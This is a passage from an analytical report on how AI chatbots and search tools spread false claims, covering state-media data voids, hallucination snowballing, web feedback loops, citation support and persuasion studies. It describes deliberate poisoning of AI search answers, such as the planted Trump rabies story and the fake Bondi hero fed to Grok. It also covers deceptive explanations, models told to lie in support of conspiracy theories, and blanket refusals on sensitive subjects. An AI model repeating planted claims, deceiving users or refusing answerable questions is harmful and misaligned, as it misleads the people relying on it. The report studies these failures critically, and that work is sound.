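The NPR questions were all in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a NewsGuard audit that tested eleven chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24 per cent of their English answers and 33 per cent of their Mandarin answers. These figures cover only neutral and leading prompts, and they count false statements, not refusals.

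One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Mistral's chatbot found "no credible, widely reported evidence" when asked about it in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it said the claim was true and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which according to VIGINUM belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

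| Subject of the claims | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that Taiwanese news gets little international coverage, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. That would explain why claims about Taiwan did well in both languages. It does not explain why the language gap was larger for the West, where reliable reporting is plentiful. There the problem seems to be that a search in Mandarin does not reach that reporting. A data void can therefore exist in one language and not in another. (The Mandarin figures average about 32 per cent, not 33, so there may be a small error in one of them.)

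The ranking of chatbots deserves less weight because each gave only 20 such answers in each language, so Meta AI's rise from 10 to 25 per cent means three more false answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection did slightly better in Mandarin than in English. The audit also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the systems tested, and both were old versions by July 2026.

A second audit, Lin and Blachez (2026), *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The audit counts refusals as failures, and NewsGuard says that refusals on subjects sensitive to Beijing are the main cause of the gap. The figures therefore do not show that Chinese chatbots state falsehoods twice as often, and NewsGuard's public summary does not give separate rates for refusals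 and false answers.

These refusals are not hallucinations, but they also differ from cases where a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. A chatbot that declines every question about a banned subject also declines those it could have answered correctly, and the user may go to a worse source.

### How an AI search tool reported Donald Trump's death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which displays AI-written answers above search results, showed users an answer saying that Donald Trump had reportedly died of rabies on 7 June. According to the answer, he had caught the disease from his vice president, JD Vance, who had also died of it, though both men were alive.

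The story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the forum has 45,000 members. A favourite joke there was that Vance had died of rabies. A site called WKNA49 then published the story as if it were news. Its name resembles those of American television stations, and Tom's Guide treats it as a real news channel, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records only that its article was false.

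Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article together with a genuine ABC News report, but that report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. The answer thus put a trusted outlet's name beside a planted story the outlet had never reported. The answer also repeated the invented claim that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump the infection could give him "superpowers".

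DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the coordinated joke and the tool's poor combination of sources. The poor combination of sources matters because the planted article was easy to refute. Few reliable pages discuss Trump and rabies, so a search for those words runs into a data void. But a search for what Trump had done since 7 June would have found plenty of evidence that he was alive, because a president's activities are widely reported.

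## How one error leads to further errors

Errors compound when one error makes later ones more likely, instead of just adding to errors that would have occurred anyway. For example, a false story that Trump had died of rabies spread from a joke forum to a fake news site and then to an AI answer, and each copy made the next one more likely.

Errors that share a cause are easily mistaken for errors that cause one another. If a model's training text contains little about a village, the model may get several facts about it wrong for that reason, and correcting the first error would not prevent the second. To show that one error led to others, a researcher has to change the earlier error and see whether the later ones change too.

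### Ten claims in one answer

An answer with ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be right, has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no errors. But claims can share a source or build on one another. The table compares the independent case with two others. In one, all ten claims come from a single source and are right or wrong together. In the other, each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, rising to 50 per cent if the claim before it was wrong.

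| Errors | All ten claims right | Average errors per answer | Average errors in an answer that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Single source | 95% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Compounding | 60% | 0.8 | 2.1 |

A shared source leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer answers. Compounding adds errors only after the first one, so the share of flawless answers stays at 60 per cent. A test that only counts answers with at least one error therefore can't detect compounding.

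### Snowballing within an answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. They asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 replied that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

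When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. This is better evidence of compounding than a cluster of errors, because it compares the same claim with and without the earlier mistake. However, every claim in this check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have rejected many of them whether or not it could identify the errors.

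Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. About 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, usually because one mistake in the reasoning had led to another. Both models are now obsolete, and chatbots that reason before they answer are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word.

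*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a likely mechanism, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthens the model's association with the wrong output. For instance, the words "Lion King" make "Elton John" more likely to follow.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in long answers by open models that did not reason first. A program based on Claude checked each claim against the web. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 29 per cent of claims were unsupported after a supported claim, compared with about 50 per cent after an unsupported one, which is 1.71 times as high. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.08, but it could not have been much higher because 74 per cent of claims were unsupported even after a supported one.

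To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This control is incomplete because a single answer can contain both an easy paragraph and a hard one.

The paper's figures do not support its opening statement that bigger models are less reliable. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 11 per cent at the start of an answer to about 28 per cent at the end. The smallest model's share rose from 63 to about 72 per cent. The largest model's share grew proportionally more, but it ended far below where the smallest model's began.

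Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the weaker model's word choices between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second errors. The later errors were therefore avoidable, but the experiment doesn't establish that the first false claim caused them, because that claim stayed in the text throughout. Replacing it with a true one would test this more directly.

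Follow-on errors were also harder to detect. Their semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower than that of the first error in a run, apparently because a model's answers vary less once it has begun a false account. Follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as first errors.

### Long tasks and conversations

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides the most direct test of whether earlier errors lead to later ones. Models carried out a long series of simple steps while the researchers controlled how many of the models' earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth step fell as the share of earlier errors rose, including in larger models. The task length was constant, so length alone cannot explain the fall.

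This kind of compounding seems to depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment of this design, in which models looked up numbers and added them to a running total, and reports that the effect disappeared when the models reasoned first. The evidence for compounding within an answer is therefore strong for models that answer directly and much weaker for reasoning models.

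Long tasks can fail without any compounding. A program that gets 99 per cent of its steps right, independently, has only a 14 per cent chance of completing 196 steps without an error:

0.99¹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.14

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a study by Pai and Xian in which a model made 196 calls to other programs, each dependent on earlier results, and lost track of which round it was in. In the newer paper's own tests, a model wrote down a counter at every step and did not lose count this way. But adding one to a counter is easier than most of the work people give agents.

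There is less evidence about agents that pass work to one another. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) cites a simulation in which different models shared a document database and their answers grew more alike. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, but the simulation does not show that they converge on false answers.

Early mistakes can also spread through a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. When the simulated user revealed a request bit by bit instead of all at once, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six tasks. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than when they received the whole request at once, but the gap between their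 best and worst attempts grew considerably. This is consistent with the result depending on whether an early guess happens to be right, although splitting up a request may also cause other difficulties.

Models are poor at finding their own mistakes. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), earlier research shows that they struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when someone tells them where it is. Removing the assistant's earlier replies sometimes doesn't harm the rest of the conversation. A user who suspects a false statement may therefore do better to point to it or start a new chat than to ask "Are you sure?"

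### From a chatbot to the web and back

An invented detail can outlast the conversation if someone publishes it. A search engine may then index the page, and another model may find it and cite it as a source. Few documented cases include every step of this sequence.

In a 2023 case, a researcher posted false chatbot answers as examples of hallucination. According to Sims, in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, the post influenced search results and led another chatbot to hallucinate. Disclaimers meant to warn off automated readers did not prevent this.

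A better-known case, from 2025, has an uncertain origin. The search consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity for news of her field, and it described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system that September. Google had made no such update. Both of Perplexity's citations led to marketing agencies' blogs, Ray writes in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. Other sites also carried the story, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI answers still described the update as real. Ray's theory is that a model invented the update and automated sites copied it from one another, but she did not observe either step.

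Ray then tested the later steps herself. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article about another nonexistent update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews repeated the story and added a new falsehood by connecting the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's formal announcements.

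Fake experts attributed to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, illustrate an earlier part of the loop. In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site quoted a fictitious executive director too. A model may well have invented these people, but EFF does not establish this, and it gives no example of a chatbot citing them.

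The technology site WinBuzzer published a false quotation attributed to EFF's Corynne McSherry in June 2025 and repeated it in July and August. The site's editor had written all three stories, and the error did not spread beyond his own articles. When EFF contacted him, he blamed the AI tools he used for research.

CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a similar admission by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC. He had relied on AI summaries of reports, and 15 of his 53 newsletter posts contained fabricated quotations. When one of the people he misquoted searched for the source of the words, Google's AI Overviews pointed to someone else's speech, which did not contain them. That search did not return the false quotation.

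| Case | Origin of the falsehood | Published | Later chatbot repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of hallucination, 2023 | A chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| "Perspective" update | Unknown, perhaps a model | Yes | Yes |
| Pizza update | Ray's deliberate test | Yes | Yes |
| EFF's invented experts | Unknown, perhaps a model | Yes | Not shown |
| WinBuzzer's quotation | AI tools, by the editor's account | Yes | Not shown |
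| Vandermeersch's quotations | AI summaries, by his account | Yes | Not in one search |

Of these cases, only the one from 2023 shows one model repeating what another invented. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) found several other sites that had published invented quotations from a "Dr. Emily Bell", although the real Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, has no doctorate. The shared mistake suggests a common source, which could be either another site or the same model.

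People can also carry an error from one document to the next without a second chatbot. Techdirt describes a hallucinated legal citation that went from a blog post on Reddit into a client's declaration, then into lawyers' papers and an order that a judge signed. In another case, an invented illness called bixonimania appeared in scientific papers. The researcher Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check that the writers "probably asked AI" for rare conditions, but this is an assumption.

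The loop can occur before a new model is trained. Another article in Search Engine Journal points out that a chatbot can find a false page as soon as a search engine has indexed it. *New sources of inaccuracy* presents a slower loop, through training text, only as a possibility. Crawlers do collect such pages. *I built a 60,000 page AI website* reports that OpenAI's crawler made 30,000 visits in 12 hours to a new site full of AI-written statistics, although no other site linked to it. But a visit does not show that a page later became training text.

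### What happens when AI pages fill the search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions and gradually added AI-written pages. When the AI pages made up two thirds of the collection, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten results. Answers remained about as accurate as before, at around 70 per cent. The AI pages combined information from the original ones, and 67 per cent of them were correct, compared with 52 per cent of the originals.

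The researchers also added pages in which a model had replaced true details with false ones. When these pages made up two thirds of the collection, a standard ranking program, which matches keywords, gave them 19 per cent of the top ten places. A ranking program based on a language model gave them almost none. Even with the keyword program, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, because the model writing the answers rarely cited the false pages.

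This suggests that AI-written pages do not necessarily make answers worse. But none of the added pages was based on an earlier AI-written page, so the experiment did not test what happens when models copy one another's errors.

To test repeated copying, Druck and Smith asked a model a question ten times, turned its answers into articles, added one or more of these to its sources and asked again, for up to 30 rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", GPT-5.2 first gave ten different answers. By the fifth round every answer named the same people, including one who had appeared in only half of the original answers. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, the answers settled on different names.

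The model cited its own articles more often than others, even after the researchers accounted for quality. An accidental choice in an early answer could therefore become permanent. But the study left out factual questions, so it does not show that false answers would displace accurate ones. The researchers also added no new human-written pages during the simulations, and in two of the three designs they always gave the model its own articles instead of making it find them. No experiment has yet followed a known falsehood through several rounds of copying while accurate pages compete with it.

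### The false hero of Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the gunmen. An article on a fake news site credited this to a fictional IT worker, Edward Crabtree. The site's owners had registered it that day under a name similar to that of a real outlet, The Daily Aus, and two detection tools rated the article as probably AI-written.

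The time of the first reports below comes from EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, and the other times come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6.45 pm | First reports of a gunman |
| 9.46 pm | The fake article is on X by this time |
| Monday, 12.20 am | Analyst Nathan Ruser identifies the story on X as AI-generated disinformation |
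| 12.25 am | Grok, the chatbot on X, first names Crabtree as the hero |
| The next hour or so | Grok repeats the name to several users |
| Later that night | Grok offers both names, then calls the Crabtree story fake |
| 4 am | Grok still sometimes names Crabtree |

According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, Grok correctly named Ahmed until a user gave it the contents of the fake article. Others then used its answers as evidence. One user claimed that the hero was really Crabtree, then replied to their own post to ask Grok who Crabtree was, so that the chatbot would appear to confirm the claim.

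Ruser posted the correction five minutes before Grok's first false answer, but Grok's answers did not begin to waver until about an hour later, after users had repeatedly corrected it. The false name was still appearing more than three and a half hours after the first answer. Grok may have returned to the false name because each reply depends on its own conversation, so a correction in one thread does not reach another. xAI gave no explanation and answered Information Age's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". When the magazine later asked Grok who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to the fake site.

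Grok also described the genuine video of Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that it falsely accused a victim of staging his injuries. These errors could have occurred without the Crabtree story, so there is no reason to count them as results of it. The false name is a better example of one error leading to others, because it passed from the article to Grok and from Grok into users' arguments. The number of people who saw it is unknown. Startup Daily's writer thinks that Grok's version did not spread far and that most of those who asked for it already believed the story.

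### Does the loop grow or die out?

Several things can keep a chatbot from repeating a false claim. Fact-checkers publish corrections that chatbots can find through search, such as Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*. The published list from the charity's trial of new rumours includes 60 wrong answers, and only six of them are listed again as uncorrected after its fact checks came out. Ranking programs can filter out some false pages, and models often challenge claims that others have already disputed.

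Models can also generate direct rebuttals of a rumour if they have good information. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) includes a fact-checked summary, drawn from news reports, of the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Reporters must establish the facts before anyone can write such a summary, so this defence is weakest in the first hours after an event.

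To find out whether the loop grows, researchers could borrow a measure from the study of epidemics, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a false page, this would be

R = a × s × f

- a is the number of AI answers that repeat the claim because of that page.
- s is the share of those answers that lead someone to publish a new page with the claim.
- f is the share of the new pages that search tools can find.

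The number of findable false pages grows if R stays above 1, and the loop dies out if R stays below 1. Suppose that a page causes 200 false answers, that one in 100 of those answers leads to a new page, and that search tools can find a quarter of the new pages. Then R is 200 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the average total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 pages, including the first. With an R of 0.9, the total would be 10. Even a loop that dies out can therefore leave enough pages to make a false claim look well supported.

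The cases and experiments above do not provide these numbers. Chatbot companies have records of answers, but outsiders would also need to know which pages began as an AI answer. Unusual details such as the leftover pizza could help trace those pages. Because people also copy false claims from one another, researchers would have to compare how a claim spreads with how similar claims spread when chatbots do not repeat them. They would also need to keep counting after corrections appeared, and to count new pages separately from old ones. The "Perspective" update still appeared in answers months after Ray exposed it, but that could happen even if R were zero, as long as the original pages stayed online.

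## Explanations that persuade without being right

When someone asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true, it usually gives a verdict with reasons and links. Readers who can't check the verdict have to judge it by those reasons. But a chatbot can give convincing reasons for a wrong verdict or invent reasons for a right one.

"Explanation" can mean the reasons for believing a verdict, or it can mean an account of how the model reached that verdict. A doctor who points to an X-ray normally means both: the X-ray shows a fracture, and seeing it led to the diagnosis. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting likely words, and nothing forces those words to match the computation behind the verdict. An explanation can therefore have any of these qualities without the others:

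- It is supported if its claims follow from the sources given for them.
- It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is right.
- It is faithful if it reports what in fact led the model to its answer. (Surveys of hallucination also call text "faithful" when it agrees with its source, which here counts as support.)

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as deciding correctly whether to believe a claim.

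### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

One false claim is that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are bright orange so that search teams can find them. In this table's hypothetical examples, a chatbot has found a page with this information and correctly replies "False" in every row.

| Reason in the reply | What led the model to its verdict | Supported | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
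| "The page says recorders are bright orange." | The page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The page says recorders are bright orange." | Its training text | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The page says recorders store cockpit sound." | Its training text | Yes | No | No |
| "A 1974 treaty banned black paint on recorders." | Its training text | No | Yes | No |
| "Claims like this are usually trick questions." | That pattern | No | No | Yes |

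The treaty is made up, so the reply contains a hallucination even though its verdict is right. A test that scores only verdicts would miss the hallucination, and a reader might cite the treaty elsewhere.

The replies about orange paint are identical, so no reader could tell which one is faithful. The unfaithful one isn't a hallucination, because the information that recorders are orange is on the page. If the model added "I based my answer on this page" to the unfaithful reply, that would be a false statement about itself.

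An explanation with all three qualities can still be wrong. A model can find a planted article, rely on it and report its contents accurately, yet reach a false verdict.

Models can also write arguments for whichever side they are asked to support. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When arguing against it, ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had already been there. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". The study used GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably argue the false side better.

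### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, propose a formal definition for explanations that convince without being faithful. They give each explanation E a plausibility score P and a faithfulness score F, and count it as hallucinated when

P ≥ 4 and F ≤ 2

The idea is sensible, but the scores use only the text of the explanation. F starts at 1 and gains a point for each of these features:

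- It repeats at least 30 per cent of the question's keywords.
- It contains the model's answer.
- Its consecutive steps share enough words.
- It contains a word such as "because" or "therefore".

P also starts at 1 and rises with length, use of markers such as "first" and "second", reuse of the question's vocabulary, and overlap between neighbouring sentences.

The explanation with the invented treaty, "The black box in a plane is not black, because a 1974 treaty banned black paint, so the claim is false", repeats the question's keywords, contains the answer and uses "because". It therefore scores at least 4 for faithfulness, regardless of whether the treaty exists or what happened inside the model. An explanation counts as hallucinated only if it is fairly long and has at most one of the four features in the list, and text like that is unlikely to convince many people.

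Sahoo and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 0.5 per cent, or about five explanations in 999, for a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Because of how the scores work, we can infer little from this rate about how often the model's explanations were unfaithful. They also report that F agrees closely with human ratings of 200 explanations. But the raters judged how faithful the explanations seemed, and they couldn't see the model's computation either.

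A better test is to delete, hide or replace parts of the model's input and measure how the output changes, using methods that Sun describes. If a reply cites a page in support of its verdict, a researcher can remove the page and ask again. A different verdict would show that the page mattered, though perhaps not for the stated reason. The same verdict would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used the page or might have learned the same fact from its training text. Because such measures can mislead, Sun also proposes a way to test them.

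Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more to examine. But that reasoning is also generated text, and it can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Tracing activity inside the network, as Anthropic did for the question about Michael Batkin, gives more direct evidence, but so far only for a few prompts at a time.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

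Whether a cited page supports a claim is much easier to test, since anyone can open the page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), at Washington University in St. Louis, tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches from servers in Virginia, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into atomic claims and compared 98,020 of these with the full text of the cited pages.

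About one claim in nine (11.0 per cent) lacked support, in one of three ways:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source says it only loops around it) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

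Two people reviewed 100 of the checking program's judgements, and 98 matched their final labels. But a claim it marked as unsupported may well be true. The program did not read social media or YouTube pages, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather summaries also did badly, probably because Google took live figures from a data feed and the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

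Unsupported claims tend to cluster. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average. If each had an independent 11 per cent chance of lacking support, 78 per cent of Overviews would contain at least one such claim:

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78

In fact, 58 per cent of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which is lower than the share expected if unsupported claims occurred independently of one another.

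Two other studies found much less support. Oumi, an AI company, checked Overviews on short factual questions from SimpleQA. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 3,481. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

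| Study | Questions | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 11% |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | 43% (corrected estimate) |

Xu and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of health claims lacked support, so the subject alone cannot explain the gap. Most of their searches were a few words long, while the Northwestern questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to each statement.

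The Northwestern team also used a checking program made by Oumi, which was stricter than human coders. It found support for 54 of 100 sample statements, while the coders found support for 67. The team's estimate of 43 per cent allows for this difference, but the true figure could be between 31 and 55 per cent. A further fifth of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

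Judging by Oumi's figures, support seems to be only a slight indication that an answer is right. Of the 4,876 claims Oumi checked, 63 per cent were supported claims in correct Overviews and 29 per cent were unsupported claims in correct Overviews. Supported and unsupported claims in incorrect Overviews each made up 4 per cent. So 94 per cent of supported claims came from a correct Overview (63/67), compared with 88 per cent of unsupported ones (29/33).

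Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and how well an Overview met criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored 40 per cent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39 per cent. One possible reason is that the model writes its answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards, which would make the citations unfaithful. The study can't separate this from other causes, such as outdated pages. Its accuracy score is also an imprecise measure for this purpose, because 89 per cent of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which has no citations to assess.

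Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. According to The Decoder, the share of correct AI Overviews whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the benchmark contains errors. The objection is fair for the accuracy scores, but an error in the answer key does not change whether a page supports a claim.

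Fortune (2025) reported in March on a study in which AI search tools invented links. An invented link usually fails when someone clicks it. If the page is real but doesn't contain the cited claim, the user has to read the page to find out.

### What explanations do to readers

Si and colleagues tested how well readers judge claims when nobody has checked the explanation for them. Eighty paid participants each judged 20 claims that people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw Wikipedia passages, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. ChatGPT was right about 78 per cent of the claims.

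| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims with 74 per cent accuracy, and those who read the passages with 73 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw only the claim. Explanations also took less time than passages, at one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed anything odd. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

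The result was less favourable for news headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines, and asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. They measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed. Fact checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Fact checks by ChatGPT, again GPT-3.5, lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

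ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labelled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, while it labelled four as false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13. Among people who saw its answers, belief in the four true headlines it labelled false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that got uncertain answers rose by 9 points, perhaps because some readers take "I don't have any information on whether this happened" to mean that it may well have. A result from two headlines needs replicating, but it suggests that an uncertain answer about a rumour can make people more likely to believe it. The human fact checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT could seldom do this because it lacked information about the stories, so a chatbot with web search might do better.

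In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated headlines or trivia before and after seeing an AI verdict. Half the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older model. False verdicts shifted beliefs more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither reflective thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants, but they were harder to convince when the verdict did not follow logically from the reason.

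The researchers picked the best of several generated explanations, so the result applies to selected deceptive explanations, not to everyday errors. One published example also has its labels reversed. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, labels an explanation about matte black paint as honest, and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. One mislabeled item among 28 trivia statements would not overturn the result, but it does show how easily people checking for errors can miss a plausible but wrong explanation, since each author had verified the explanations independently.

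In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from 2024. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, and they could open two evidence documents in the same window. They used the verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Adding an explanation did not significantly change either figure.

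Explanations made people check less of the evidence. With an explanation, 55 to 57 per cent of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83 per cent without one. People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind ordinary links, only 10 to 28 per cent of participants clicked on them.

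These conditions probably made people more careful than usual. Half of the verdicts were wrong, the task was to evaluate them, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. Statistics would be a poor guide to the quality of a language model's output, because a model can generate them as easily as any other text.

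### Conversations that change beliefs

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a chatbot durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues replicated the immediate fall and also tested whether a chatbot could increase belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows how belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

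| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The researchers had given the models permission to lie in every row except the second. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the researchers told it to raise belief. All of these models date from early 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones.

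Truth gave no consistent advantage in these conversations. Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive either, since Claude moved people at least as far as Gemini did with about half the share of false claims. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when it had to be accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to selective use of true facts without the context that would weaken them, so an explanation can be supported by facts and still be a half-truth.

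In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the chatbots that argued against the theories received higher ratings, so it is unclear which kind of argument people find more plausible.

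Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for their theory then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims, and their belief ended up about 6 points lower than it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed each false claim, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to find a correction alone, perhaps weeks later.

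Political arguments from language models can also become less accurate as they become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

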